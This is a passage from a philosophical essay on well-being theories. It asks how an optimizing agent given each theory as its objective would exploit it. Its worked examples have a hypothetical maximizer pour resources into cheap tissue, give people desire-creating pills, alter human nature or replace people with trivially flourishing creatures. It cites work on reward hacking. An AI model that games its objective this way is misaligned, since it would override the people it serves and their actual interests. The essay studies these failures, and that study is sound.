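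The converse is false, because two theories can share a best outcome and disagree about everything below it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on inferring goals from behaviour, makes the same point about policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Two reward functions that put all policies in the same order have the same best policies, but two that have the same best policies may order the rest differently. So an explanation changes what a maximizer would do only if it changes the top of the ranking.

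### Three ways to change the ranking

Hugh's explanation could change the ranking in three ways:

- Something that is not on the list might have the unifying property.
- The listed goods might have the property in different amounts from the weights that Nora gives them.
- The property might supply a common unit for goods that Nora does not know how to trade off.

Some explanations do none of this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crisp remarks that a list theorist could say that her goods share just one thing, namely that every one of them advances well-being in its own way. Suppose Nora adopts this as her explanation. If something off the list turned out to advance well-being, she would have to add it, but she would have had to do that anyway. She also learns nothing about how much weight to give friendship or how to compare it with pleasure. Her ranking stays as it was, and so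 does the behaviour of a maximizer that follows it. (If we gave the agent only the words "advances well-being", without the list, it would have no ranking at all until someone told it what advances well-being.)

The explanation doesn't change what a maximizer would do, because it has almost no content. T. M. Scanlon thinks a theory of well-being would have to explain both what unifies the different goods and how to compare them, and he doubts that anyone will find such a theory. Crisp replies that Scanlon's own goods have something in common, since all are constituents of well-being. At best, this explains what unifies the goods, but not how to compare them. It also doesn't answer Bradley's complaint that the list of goods is arbitrary.

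Hugh wants to say more than that, so we need to know what his extra claim does to the ranking.

### A list with numbers

Suppose an agent has 100 units of resources to divide between knowledge (*k*), friendship (*f*) and pleasure (*p*), and that Nora's list objective is

3√*k* + 2√*f* + 5√*p*.

The numbers are invented. The square roots mean that each extra unit spent on a good adds less than the one before, which seems reasonable for a fixed number of people with limited time for study and friends.

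At the best split, moving a little from one good to another cannot raise the score, so one more unit must add the same amount whichever good it goes to. One more unit adds about 3/(2√*k*) if it goes to knowledge, 2/(2√*f*) if it goes to friendship and 5/(2√*p*) if it goes to pleasure. These amounts are equal when √*k*, √*f* and √*p* are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 5, so *k*, *f* and *p* are in the ratio 9 : 4 : 25. Since 9 + 4 + 25 = 38, knowledge gets 9/38 of the resources. Out of 100 units, that is 23.7 for knowledge, with 10.5 for friendship and 65.8 for pleasure. The best score from *R* units is √(38*R*), which is 61.6 for 100 units.

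Now suppose Hugh's property gives the goods different weights. One of the rivals Prinzing imagines grants that we are social and emotional beings but thinks that being valuers is a deeper fact about us. Someone who ranks the parts of our nature this way would presumably weight the corresponding goods to match. If Hugh thinks we are social beings above all, he might swap the weights of friendship and pleasure. His maximizer then puts 65.8 units into friendship and 10.5 into pleasure. By Nora's weights, this outcome scores 47.0, about a quarter less than the best she could have had. Nora would mind, but people would still have all three goods, and reasonable people already disagree about this sort of thing.

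A common unit makes a bigger difference. Suppose Nora had never accepted the formula and thought only that more of each good is better, other things being equal. She could not say whether 23.7, 10.5 and 65.8 units is better than 60, 20 and 20, because each split has more of something. No way of spending all 100 units would be better than any other, so a maximizer could choose any of them. If Hugh can measure how much each good fulfils human nature, he can add up the results, and one split comes out best. Lovett (2024) defends a property that also comes in amounts. On that theory, your life goes better for you the more the good is manifest in it, or the more it is manifest in the good. This is supposed to account for achievements, friendships, knowledge, pleasures and virtues.

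A common unit also sets exchange rates between goods. If we drop friendship from the formula, the best score from *R* units is √(34*R*), which passes 61.6 once *R* reaches about 112. The agent would therefore agree to abolish friendship in return for twelve more units of resources. Scanlon might take this as support for his view that well-being is not a "sphere of compensation", in which a gain in one good makes up for a loss in another. He says that giving up comfort now for health later feels like a sacrifice. Crisp disagrees. He says that giving blood feels like a small sacrifice to him, but that when he goes to the dentist he is just weighing present pains against future ones. He also points out that people do have to compare goods, for example when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from their friends and family. That seems right, and Nora will need some way to make such comparisons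 too, but it does not follow that she needs one that would trade away friendship for twelve units of resources.

### An item off the list

The first of the three ways, in which something off the list has the property, does the most damage. Suppose the property objective gives the listed goods exactly the points that Nora gives them, so that Hugh and Nora agree about every outcome that contains only those goods. But suppose some other item also yields the unifying property, at a constant rate of *c* points per unit of resources. The item might be something very simple that an agent can copy. The rate stays constant because the thousandth copy has as much of the property as the first.

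If the agent keeps *R* units for the list and spends the rest on the item, it scores

√(38*R*) + *c*(100 − *R*).

Moving one unit from the list to the item loses about √38/(2√*R*) points and gains *c*. The agent keeps moving resources until the loss equals the gain, at *R* = 38/(4*c*²) = 9.5/*c*². If that is 100 or more, the agent leaves the list alone, so it starts spending on the item only when *c* exceeds √0.095, or about 0.31.

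| Points per unit from the item | Units spent on the item | Knowledge, friendship, pleasure | Score on the list objective | Score on the property objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 23.7, 10.5, 65.8 | 61.6 | 61.6 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 9, 4, 25 | 38 | 69 |
| 1 | 90.5 | 2.25, 1, 6.25 | 19 | 109.5 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.06 | 1.9 | 1,001 |

At 0.2 points per unit, the two objectives still rank some outcomes differently. For example, Hugh's objective ranks an outcome in which the agent wastes ten units below one in which it spends them on the item, while Nora's ranks the two equally. But the best outcome is the same under both objectives, so the maximizer does the same thing.

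The row for 0.5 is perhaps the most surprising. At the original best split, the listed goods bring in 61.6 points for 100 units, an average of about 0.62 a unit, which is more than the item's 0.5. The agent still spends 62 of the 100 units on the item, because the last unit spent on the listed goods in the original split adds only 0.31 points.

The threshold also falls as the agent's resources grow. With *R* units in total it is about 3.1/√*R*, so an agent with 10,000 units will put some into the item if it yields more than 0.031 points per unit. If the item yields 0.2, an agent with 100 units puts nothing into it, while an agent with 10,000 puts in about 9,760. A test of the two objectives on only the smaller agent would therefore find no difference in its behavior.

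If the item also had diminishing returns, it would get a share of the resources instead of nearly all of them. The form of the sum matters just as much for lists without a unifying property. The square roots are also why a little friendship remains in every row, though I don't find a hundredth of a unit very reassuring.

### Could the property occur only on the list?

Hugh will probably reply that no such item exists, because nothing except knowledge, friendship and pleasure fulfils human nature. If he is right about every reachable outcome, the two objectives are the same and his explanation is harmless. But it matters what kind of claim this is.

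The match between the list and what fulfils human nature might hold only in the world so far. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a well-known example about animals. Suppose that every creature with a backbone has kidneys and every creature with kidneys has a backbone. The words "vertebrate" and "renate" (a creature with kidneys) then pick out the same animals but mean different things. A farmer who wanted vertebrates and ordered renates would get what he wanted. A powerful agent trying to make as many renates as possible would have no reason to give them backbones, and might well breed something with kidneys and no spine if it could. If Hugh's evidence is that everything we know of that fulfils human nature is already on the list, he is in the farmer's position.

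Hugh also cannot check the unseen outcomes one at a time. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimizing general-purpose AI, human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many edge cases implicit, so nobody can specify them exhaustively. Hugh needs an argument that, given what the property is, only the listed goods could have it. Geometry has such arguments. Having equal sides and having equal angles are different properties, but we can prove that every triangle with one has the other, including triangles nobody has drawn. The proof covers only triangles, though. A rhombus has equal sides but usually unequal angles. An argument about human nature would likewise have to cover everything the agent could make, not just lives that resemble ours.

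Hugh could make the argument easy by building the list into the property. If "fulfilling human nature" means fulfilling it *through* knowledge, friendship or pleasure, nothing off the list can have the property. But then the property is little more than a name for the list. A property that is more independent of the list explains more, but it is also harder to rule out that something else has it. As the triangles show, a property can be independent of a list and still belong to nothing off it. But claims about human nature are far from precise enough for that kind of proof.

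Hugh might claim only that the property and the list *almost* always go together. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls two reward functions *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the expected reward on one and lowers it on the other. It proves a theorem about an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and a range of policies that includes every small adjustment to at least one policy in it. If two reward functions are unhackable over that range, and neither gives all the policies the same score, they must rank the policies in the same order. The same holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best. So even if the property and the list almost always go together, some change of behaviour makes things better by Hugh's objective and worse by Nora's, unless the two objectives rank the policies in exactly the same order.

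The theorem guarantees that such a change exists, but a maximizer need not make it. In the example with an item worth 0.2, an agent with 100 units that spent 10 on the list and wasted the rest could switch to spending 5 on the list and 95 on the item. The list score would fall from 19.5 to 13.8, and the property score would rise from 19.5 to 32.8. But a maximizer would choose neither allocation, because spending all 100 units on the list scores higher on both objectives.

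Hugh can therefore argue more modestly that anything off the list that has the property is scarce or takes a lot of resources to produce. If the agent can usefully spend only five units on the item, the goods on the list lose at most five units. This argument is a claim about technology more than about well-being, and it becomes less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.

### A new good or an exploit?

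Sometimes Hugh should welcome an item that was not on his list. Crisp, following Aristotle, says that a list should include every good, so a list of only friendship and pleasure is unsatisfactory if knowledge also makes people better off. Suppose that making music fulfils human nature as much as knowledge does, but Hugh left it out. A maximizer that put resources into music would be correcting his mistake.

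Now suppose the item is a small piece of living tissue that only exercises one human capacity, over and over. If it has Hugh's property, his theory treats it the same way as music. The maximizer cannot tell the new good from the exploit, because nothing in its objective distinguishes them.

We can try to separate them by asking whether we would think the item good for anyone if we knew everything about it except that it had the property. Crisp thinks that reflective judgement is all we have to go on when we decide what belongs on a list, and that the same is true of hedonism and the desire theory. Music passes this test easily, and the tissue does not. But if the tissue has the property and is good for nobody, the property is not enough to make something good. An exploit of Hugh's theory is therefore also a counterexample to it, unless our judgement about the tissue is mistaken, as someone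 who welcomes hedonium would say.

Hugh could respond by changing the property, for instance by requiring that the fulfilment take place within a person's life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing describes two ways of making such adjustments in ethics. One is to construct whatever ranking of outcomes reproduces the verdicts we started with. The other is to adjust the ranking and the verdicts to each other until they fit, giving up some verdicts if necessary. Some philosophers call the results of the first method gimmicky, and Hugh should worry about the same objection. If he adds an exception each time someone finds an exploit, his property will end up only restating "advances well-being" at greater length.

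He might also use the property only to explain why friendship, knowledge and pleasure are on the list, as with the height law in the last section. His maximizer would then have Nora's list as its objective, and a piece of tissue would not count toward that objective just for having the property. He would still have to explain why such tissue does not belong on the list.

Hugh may well be unsure whether the tissue is good, but an agent that shared his doubts would not necessarily be cautious. Suppose the agent is certain about the listed goods and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the tissue is good, in which case it is worth 10 points per unit. If the agent maximizes its expected score, it counts the tissue as worth 1 point per unit, and gives 90.5 of the 100 units to the tissue and one to friendship.

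## Is the property itself worth producing?

Hugh's maximizer spends most of its resources on a scrap of tissue because its objective counts the fulfilment of human nature wherever it occurs. Hugh may protest that he wants people to have knowledge, friends and pleasure, and that he brought in human nature only to explain why these things are good for them. He has a point. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch, your promise explains why you should go, but it gives you no reason to make more promises so that you can keep them. T. M. Scanlon similarly remarks that if a woman betrayed one friend to make several new ones, we would not take this as a sign of how much she values friendship.

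So a property can explain why something is good without being worth producing. A maximizer uses only a theory's ranking of outcomes, which makes it difficult to give it an objective that respects this distinction. Desire theorists have argued over a version of this problem for decades.

### A pebble in your pocket

Suppose Ronnie wants to dance and does. On the object view from the last section, only the dancing is good for him, while on the combo view the good is the combination of his wanting to dance and his dancing. The names come from Ben Bradley. In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) had already taken opposite sides on the same question about preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Rabinowicz thinks the things people prefer are valuable, while Österberg thinks the satisfaction of their preferences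 is. In a short Swedish version of the paper, Rabinowicz (1996) writes that they tried to clarify their disagreement, not to settle it.

Mark Schroeder uses the example of Ronnie to make a point about reasons. The reason for Ronnie to go to the party is that there will be dancing. His desire to dance explains why this is a reason for him and not for someone who hates dancing, but the desire is not part of the reason. Van Weelden says the same about well-being and prefers the object view, partly because it fits what people care about. Ronnie cares about dancing but may not care about the more complicated fact that he wants to dance and is dancing.

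The object view seems to be what Hugh needs, since on that view the desire explains why the dancing is good, but only the dancing is good. To see whether it would restrain a maximizer, imagine that a pebble you don't care about has been in your coat pocket for years. A pill would give you a harmless, lifelong desire to have it there, with a strength of 5 on some scale, and would change nothing else about you. (In a similar case from Christoph Fehige, we paint the tree nearest Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. He asks whether we have done her a favour.) Should an agent that wants your life to go well give you the pill?

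| How we score the outcomes | No pill | Pill |
|---|---|---|
| Combo view | 0 | 5 |
| Object view, using the desires you have in each outcome | 0 | 5 |
| Object view, using the desires you have without the pill | 0 | 0 |
| Object view, using the desires the pill gives you | 5 | 5 |

The combo view favours the pill because you both want the pebble and have it only if you take the pill. The object view also favours the pill if we score each outcome by what you want in that outcome, since the pebble is then worth 0 to you without the pill and 5 with it. So we can keep desires in the background, as Van Weelden recommends, and still favour the pill.

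The object view counts against giving you the pill only if we score both outcomes by the desires you have without it. You then gain nothing from wanting the pebble, so if you would rather avoid the pill's slightly bitter taste, the agent should not give you the pill.

The last row also shows a tie, but only because it counts the pebble as good for you even if you never take the pill and never care about the pebble, which is strange. The tie also wouldn't reliably stop a maximizer from giving you the pill. Suppose the maximizer scores every outcome by people's actual desires, meaning the ones they turn out to have. Its own choice determines which desires those will be. If it gives you the pill, it will end up in a world that it scores at 5, and if it doesn't, in one that it scores at 0. A maximizer that compares those two numbers will give you the pill.

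The difference in ranking therefore comes from holding your desires fixed, not from the choice between the object view and the combo view by itself. The object view makes holding them fixed natural, because it treats the desire as a way of picking out what is good. A combo theorist could also refuse to count desires that come from pills, but it is hard to see why she would. If the combination is what is good, a combination whose desire comes from a pill should be as good as any other.

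The problem gets worse when an agent is responsible for a whole population. Suppose that easing one person's back pain would satisfy a desire of strength 20 and use 50 units of resources, while a pill uses one unit. With the same 50 units, the agent could give pills to fifty people who already have pebbles in their pockets, satisfying desires with a total strength of 250. On the combo view, the agent should leave the back pain untreated until no one is left who can take on another desire.

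It could do even better on a theory that Heathwood (2006) defends in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, where the good combination is a desire and the *belief* that one is getting what one wants. Heathwood argues that pleasure just is this kind of satisfaction, so his theory is also a form of hedonism. An agent that followed this theory could take the pebble back, as long as you still believed it was in your pocket.

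*The Desire Machine*, a paper on desire theories, describes an extreme version of the pill case. Neurosurgeons alter a person so that she wants everything that actually happens. None of her desires are frustrated, but because she approves of everything, she has no motive to act and sinks into lethargy. This case is harder for desire theorists than Nozick's machine, which simulates a world that fits a person's desires. They can say that the person in Nozick's machine does not really get what she wants, but this person does, because her desires have been changed to fit the real world.

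### Whose desires count, and when

Brian Barry thought that the pill objection rests on a misreading of the desire theory. When we say that it is good for people to get what they want, we mean that it is good for them to satisfy the wants they actually have, not that they should have as many satisfied wants as possible. He borrowed a slogan from population ethics, where some philosophers favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Similarly, his desire theorists favour satisfying the desires people have but are neutral about creating new desires that would be satisfied.

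That position is attractive and gives the right answer about the pebble, but it is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose someone slipped you the pill last year, and today a thief takes the pebble. You are upset, and you seem to have lost something you had reason to care about. If we still score outcomes by the desires you would have had without the pill, the thief has done you no harm.

People's desires also change without pills. In one of Heathwood's cases, a man has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. If his old desires count, we benefit him by making him sit through music he no longer likes. Heathwood concludes that a satisfied desire counts only if the person has it while she is getting what she desires. That solves the birthday case, but the desire the pill gives you then counts again,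 since you will want the pebble for as long as you have it.

We could try leaving out only those desires whose existence depends on the choice at hand. Your future desire for the pebble would not count when an agent is deciding whether to give you the pill, but it would count when a thief is deciding whether to rob you a year later, because you will have the desire whatever the thief does. This fits our judgements about both cases, but it makes how well your life goes depend on who is choosing and when, so there is no longer one ranking for a maximizer to follow. The rule also excludes too many desires. If the pill gave you a lifelong craving for a pebble on the far side of the moon, that desire would also depend on the agent's choice, so the agent would have no reason to spare you the craving.

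To avoid that, we might penalize the agent when a new desire is frustrated and give it no credit when one is satisfied. Fehige holds a similar view about all desires, on which a frustrated desire is bad for a person and satisfying it only removes the bad. You score 0 with the pill and the pebble, −5 with the pill and no pebble, and 0 without the pill, so the agent has no reason to give you the pill. But 0 is now the best score anyone can have. A person with no desires gets it, while anyone with a few disappointments scores lower. An agent with this objective therefore has a reason to remove people's desires, which is another way of changing the standard. Fehige accepts that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born.

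Dale Dorsey keeps the scores but separates them from what a person has reason to do. In his main example, discussed in *Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022), an air force pilot called Faith has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which we may assume she will pass, or take a pill that replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire to be a pilot, which she already is. Both choices give her the same amount of satisfaction. Dorsey thinks she should still take the tests, because her reasons depend on what she wants now.

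Yu objects that people sometimes have self-interested reasons to change what they want. Someone who would love Burmese food but has never eaten it has a reason to try it, even though she now wants Japanese food more. A would-be violinist with no musical talent and a gift for engineering would be better off wanting to be an engineer. A man who longs to be taller but can't change his height would be better off without that desire. An objective that counted only present desires would have trouble with these cases, though perhaps less than it seems. Most people already want to enjoy their meals and avoid misery, so their present desires can often give them a reason to make the change.

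Yu's solution relies on such background desires. Faith probably wants to keep the ambitions that make her who she is, and does not want anyone to tamper with her mind. If we count these desires, the pill is worse for her than the tests. The same reply works for the pebble. If you have a desire of strength 10 that nobody should alter your mind with drugs, taking the pill scores 5 − 10 = −5. But if we score outcomes by the desires people have in them, the reply fails against an agent that can make a pill that removes your objection while giving you the desire for the pebble.

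*The Desire Machine* describes the same dilemma in general terms. If we judge a change of desires by the person's earlier desires, almost every change looks like a mistake, including a child's giving up the wish to be an astronaut. If we judge it by her later ones, then the easier a desire is to satisfy, the better it is to acquire, which leads to the machine. Requiring new desires to cohere with old ones isn't enough, because a grown woman's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five. The paper proposes that some things are more worth wanting than others, and that a satisfied desire adds more to a person's well-being the more *fitting* it is. If a desire for a pebble in one's pocket has a fittingness of 0.01, the pill adds 0.05 instead of 5.

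This does change the ranking. It also requires a standard independent of what the person wants, and the paper accepts that the result is no longer a purely subjective theory. The standard can vary between individuals. Dog food, for example, is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner. But someone still has to say what is worth wanting, which is much the same job as drawing up a list of goods.

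Each camp in the older dispute accuses the other of having an objective list theory. Van Weelden argues that if the combination of desire and satisfaction is good for you whether or not you care about having satisfied desires, then the combo view is a list theory with one item on its list. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), commenting on Rabinowicz and Österberg, quote Torbjörn Tännsjö's charge against the object view. On Rabinowicz's version of that view, our actual preferences fix what is valuable in every possible situation, including those in which nobody wants it. If we want the rain forests to survive even in a world where no one would care about them, their survival would be valuable there too.

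Both charges seem right, and a maximizer would treat the two lists very differently. Under the combo view, its objective is the property itself, since it has reason to produce satisfied desires of any sort wherever it can. Under the object view with fixed desires, its objective is a list of whatever people want now. A theorist who thinks that a property only explains her list should therefore want her theory to work like the object view with fixed desires.

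But fixing the list in this way creates its own problem. Van Roojen (1996) points out that, where people's desires would be different, such a theory recommends giving them what we want, not what they want. He thinks someone concerned with people's welfare should instead want for them whatever they would want in their own circumstances, which amounts to the second row of the table. McNaughton and Garrard mention the limiting case, in which we prefer a world without sentient beings. On Rabinowicz's view, that world could be valuable even though it would contain no one for whom anything could be good.

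### Conditions and the things they make good

Hugh's property is not a desire, but other philosophers have drawn the same distinction for goodness in general. Christine Korsgaard separates two easily confused questions: whether we value a thing for its own sake or as a means, and whether its value depends on some condition outside it. Kant thought that happiness is good as an end, but only if the happy person has a good will. Someone who agrees does not want happiness as a means to a good will. Korsgaard also mentions beautifully enamelled frying pans, which we may value partly for their own sake, but would not if they had no place in our kitchens.

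Jonathan Dancy makes a related point about reasons. If I promise to do something, my promise is a reason to do it. The promise would not be a reason if someone had forced me to make it, but the absence of force is not a further reason. Dancy calls such conditions *enablers*. Hugh could say that friendship is good for us and that its suiting human nature is an enabler, a condition that lets friendship be good but is not itself one of the good things.

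Let *f* be the amount of friendship in an outcome, and let *c* be 1 if friendship suits the people in it and 0 if it does not. Hugh's score for friendship is *f* × *c*. The piece of tissue contains no friendship, so it scores zero, however intensely it exercises some human capacity. The property objective would rank it much higher. Meeting the condition has no value without friendship, just as being unforced has no value when nobody has made a promise.

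But the score is *f* × *c* whether Hugh calls *c* a condition or says that the real good is the combination "friendship that suits our nature". An agent that can change *c* will do so if that raises the score. If human nature determines what is on the list, and the agent may change human nature, it can breed people whose nature suits sorting gravel as well as ours suits friendship, and then give them gravel to sort. To prevent this, Hugh has to judge every outcome by human nature as it is now, just as we had to hold the standard fixed with the pebble. He would then have to accept that his objective does not count it if people naturally come to flourish in new ways.

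Dancy also has a category of *intensifiers*, which strengthen a reason without being separate reasons. If someone needs help, that is a reason to help her, and it is stronger if I am the only other person around. Hugh's property would be an intensifier if friendships were better the more they fulfilled human nature. Then *c* could take values above 1. With ten units of friendship, raising *c* from 1 to 3 raises the score from 10 to 30, as much as adding twenty units of friendship would. The agent still needs some friendship, because the score is zero without it, but it may put most of its effort into the property after all. An explanation is much safer if the property only determines whether something is good, and not also how good it is.

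The promise at the start of this section suggests another way to keep an agent from producing a property for its own sake. If we give one point for every promise kept, a maximizer will make millions of trivial promises and keep them all. If we instead subtract a point for every promise broken and score everything else at 0, it has no reason to make any. This matches the common-sense view that we should keep our promises but need not look for occasions to make them.

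This works for promises because a person who never makes one may be missing nothing. It does not work for friendship, because someone with good friends is better off than someone who has never had a friend and so has never lost one. If having friends scores above zero, a maximizer has a reason to create more friendship. If it never does, the maximizer has no reason to mind its absence. Hugh has to accept that at least some things on his list are worth producing, though he can still deny that the property behind them is.

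### A dress that belonged to Princess Diana

Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen defend another way in which a thing's value can depend on something outside it. People value a dress because it was Princess Diana's. They need not value it as a means to anything, such as warmth or profit, and an exact copy would not have the same value for them. So the dress seems to be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to her. Van Weelden makes a similar point in reply to the objection that, on the object view, the value of Ronnie's dancing does not come from the dancing alone. Whatever is good *for* Ronnie has to stand in some relation to him anyway, so it is no surprise if his attitudes make a difference.

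Other philosophers, including Michael Zimmerman, hold that the value, strictly speaking, belongs to a state of affairs, such as the existence of this dress that Diana wore. That state includes the connection to Diana, so its value doesn't depend on anything outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that this gets the order wrong. If we care about the dress continuing to exist, that is because we care about the dress.

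Their reply is persuasive, but the dispute doesn't change the ranking. For each valuable thing, we can give the same score to the state of affairs in which that thing exists with its history. So an agent would look after the dress equally well on either account.

It matters more whether the objective is about this particular dress or dresses of this kind. If it is about this one, making others is pointless. If it counts every dress that Diana wore, an agent in 1990 might have arranged for her to try on thousands of dresses a day, for a second each. Since her death in 1997 nobody can add to the total, so an agent with the same objective would now, at worst, store the existing dresses very carefully. A property that depends on the past is hard to mass-produce once the relevant past is over. Someone who thinks that friendships are good because of a long shared history has some of this protection,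 since an agent cannot produce forty years together in a week, though a powerful agent could start now and may have plenty of time.

### Keeping what is already valuable

In his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, the left-wing political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended what he called a conservative attitude to valuable things. He thought that people who want as much value as possible care about valuable things only as containers for value, and would destroy a good thing to replace it with a slightly better one. Cohen thought we have reason to cherish the particular valuable things that exist, and to regret losing one even when its replacement is as good or better, though he allowed that a large enough gain can justify a replacement. He also noticed that we get attached to things with no special merit, as he did to an eraser he had used for decades and did not want to replace. If you had grown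 fond of your pebble in the same way, it would matter to you without a pill.

Suppose a bronze statue is worth 10 and we could melt it down to make one worth 12. An agent that maximizes the total value existing at the end would melt the old statue, and Cohen would keep it. Such an agent can't share Cohen's attitude, because it only compares scores and he thinks the old statue is not just a score. But a maximizer's objective can also take account of what happened on the way to the outcome.

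Cohen's distinction implies a definite change in the ranking, which a maximizer can follow if the ranking includes a penalty for destroying valuable things. Suppose an agent can melt a statue worth 10 to make one worth 12. If the penalty is half the value of the thing destroyed, melting the statue yields 12 − 5 = 7, so the agent keeps it. It would melt it only for a statue worth more than 15. A bonus for existing things would not protect the old statue, because the new one would get the bonus too once it was made. With a bonus of half a thing's value, the old statue would be worth 15 and the new one 18, so the agent would melt the old one.

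This may not capture everything Cohen had in mind. The agent would melt one statue to stop somebody else from melting two others like it, while a person who cherished that statue might refuse. A very capable agent could also find something worth more than 15 to make from almost any statue, so a fixed charge protects less as the agent's powers grow. But an infinite charge would stop the agent from ever cutting down a fine old tree to build a hospital.

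An agent that cherishes what exists must also decide how to use its remaining resources. Suppose it needs 10 of its 100 units to look after all existing friendships, books and statues, and Hugh's tissue still counts for 10 points a unit. It will protect what exists and spend the other 90 units on tissue. In about a century, everyone who has a friend today will have died, and a reason to preserve existing friendships is not a reason to ensure that anyone makes new ones.

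## Trying to exploit the main candidate properties

Hugh might do better with a different property. His scrap of tissue exercises a human capacity, but it doesn't need or enjoy anything. Philosophers have proposed that the goods on a list all perfect our nature, that they all meet our needs, that they all merit our desire, or that they are all worthwhile things we enjoy. A maximizer with any of these properties as its objective would look for a way to produce it with the fewest resources.

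The philosophers who defend these theories were not writing about maximizers, so the attempts below use the theories in a way they did not intend. To be fair to them, each attempt has the agent satisfy the theory as its defenders state it, and considers how they could reply. The theories describe what is good for one person and include no rule for adding up different lives. Where the agent creates new beings, we therefore assume that it adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever exist. An agent that served only one living person would have to change her or her surroundings instead.

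### Perfecting human nature

*Problems for Perfectionism* (Bradford 2017) describes perfectionism as the view that well-being is a matter of developing characteristically human capacities. *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism*, which draws on Thomas Aquinas to defend the view, includes among these our physical, intellectual, social and emotional powers, together with ends such as health, knowledge, friendship and beauty.

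Some perfectionists want their theory to cover more than human beings. *Prudential Perfectionism* contains a "bare bones" version, on which what is good for any being is to flourish as the kind of being it is, by developing and exercising the features characteristic of its kind. This explains why your good is different from your cat's. But suppose an agent designs a small creature whose only characteristic activity is turning to face a lamp, and the creature does this whenever the lamp comes on, all its life. On this view, the creature flourishes completely and does better than any human being, because every human leaves some part of their nature undeveloped, as a surgeon does if she never learns music.

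If the agent scores each being by the share of its nature that it realizes, human beings score poorly. Suppose a good human life realizes 60 per cent of human nature and takes 1,000 units of resources, while a lamp-turner realizes all of its nature and takes one unit. With 1,000 units, the agent can produce one human life, for a total score of 0.6, or a thousand lamp-turners, for a total score of 1,000.

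A perfectionist can answer that a human being has far more to develop, so developing 60 per cent of a human nature is worth more than fully developing a lamp-turner's. She then needs a scale for comparing natures. If she has one, the agent will design beings with even more to develop than we have, and give them the resources we were using. The result might be a very good world, but few perfectionists intend to recommend it.

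It seems better to take "human" in Bradford's definition literally. Lamp-turners have no characteristically human capacities, so they score nothing. But then the theory no longer covers cats. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that one account of well-being holds for every individual whose life can go well or badly, though some prefer different accounts for human beings and other animals. A perfectionist who wants one account has to treat human perfection as a special case of something more general, and the general account would apply to lamp-turners too. She could also say that lamp-turners have a good of their own and that the agent should promote only ours. But that is a claim about whose good matters, and we may accept it only because it favours us.

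Even on the literal reading, the agent could change human nature. In the last section, Hugh judged every outcome by human nature as it is now, which stopped the agent from breeding people to sort gravel. Is there a philosophical reason to use that standard, other than that it avoids this problem?

Suppose an injury leaves a historian with the mind of a contented toddler. Her carers keep her cheerful, and she does everything a toddler's nature calls for. Most of us think something terrible has happened to her, and a perfectionist can explain this by saying that we judge her new life by the capacities she had. An agent that turned her into a happy gravel sorter would do the same thing to her on purpose.

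It is less clear how far this reason extends. Stephen Darwall has suggested that a thing contributes to someone's welfare if one ought to want it for her sake, in so far as one cares for her. Nobody who cared for the historian would have wanted the injury for her. After it, though, someone who cares for her will want her to have her toys, because they are what she can now enjoy. The injury is also a loss to the historian, who was better off before it, whereas people born to sort gravel never had anything else to lose.

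The "bare bones" explanation also counts against fixing the standard permanently. If your good differs from your cat's because your natures differ, then the good of descendants with a different nature should differ from yours for the same reason. A perfectionist who judges those descendants by our nature has given up the explanation that made her theory attractive. The choice of when to fix the standard also looks arbitrary. If some distant ancestor had fixed it by its own nature, before there was any language, the theory would not count conversation as a good.

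A moderate version of the reply would judge each person by the capacities she has had and judge new people by whatever nature they are born with. This fits the historian's case, and the agent would gain nothing by diminishing people who are already alive. But the agent could still decide what the next generation will be like.

Bradford raises a more basic worry, which she calls the "deep problem", that perfectionists have no satisfying account of why it is valuable to develop the human essence. She ultimately argues that every theory of well-being faces a puzzle of this kind, and she may be right, but it matters here how a perfectionist solves it. *Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism* tries to explain why fulfilling a nature is good. If the explanation applied to natures in general, it would apply to the lamp-turner's too. If it applied only to us, it would have to cite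 something special about human beings, and then that special thing, rather than the fulfilment of a nature, would seem to be what makes our goods good.

Perfectionists also have to choose which of our capacities count. Critics have long raised a "wrong properties" objection, that some of what belongs to human nature does not seem worth developing, and Bradford defends perfectionism against a recent version of it. But a maximizer could exploit even a worthwhile capacity if it were easy to develop. If our physical powers count on their own, a sleeping body with excellent digestion would produce a lot of value with few resources. Some perfectionists count only what is unique to human beings, such as rationality, which excludes digestion. But as Reichlin (2025) points out in *The Desirability of the Good*, some other animals have friendships too, so friendship would also be excluded. An agent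 that maximized only uniquely human capacities might produce solitary reasoners who work through logic puzzles forever.

The best version of perfectionism probably requires one living human being to develop all the main human capacities together. The way to do that with the fewest resources is to produce a great many human lives, each with health, knowledge and friends. Those lives might be monotonous, but the agent's objective by then closely resembles a list of goods.

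### Meeting needs

Needs look harder to exploit than desires because you can't simply decide what you need. David Wiggins, among others, has written about needs of this sort, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions satisfying a basic need as a reason something might belong on a list of goods.

The most detailed recent treatment is Fardell's *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction* (2022). Fardell sets aside needs that only serve some further end, such as needing a knife to cut something, and defines a *categorical* need by three conditions: meeting it is necessary for its own sake, there is a fact about whether the person has it, whatever she currently thinks, and she cannot simply decide whether to have it.

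The last condition limits the person, but not an agent that can rebuild her. Suppose the agent gets one point for each need it meets, and the people alive have ten needs, eight of them met. The agent scores 8, or 10 if it meets the other two. If it creates a thousand creatures that each need a drop of water, and gives each one a drop, it scores at least 1,008.

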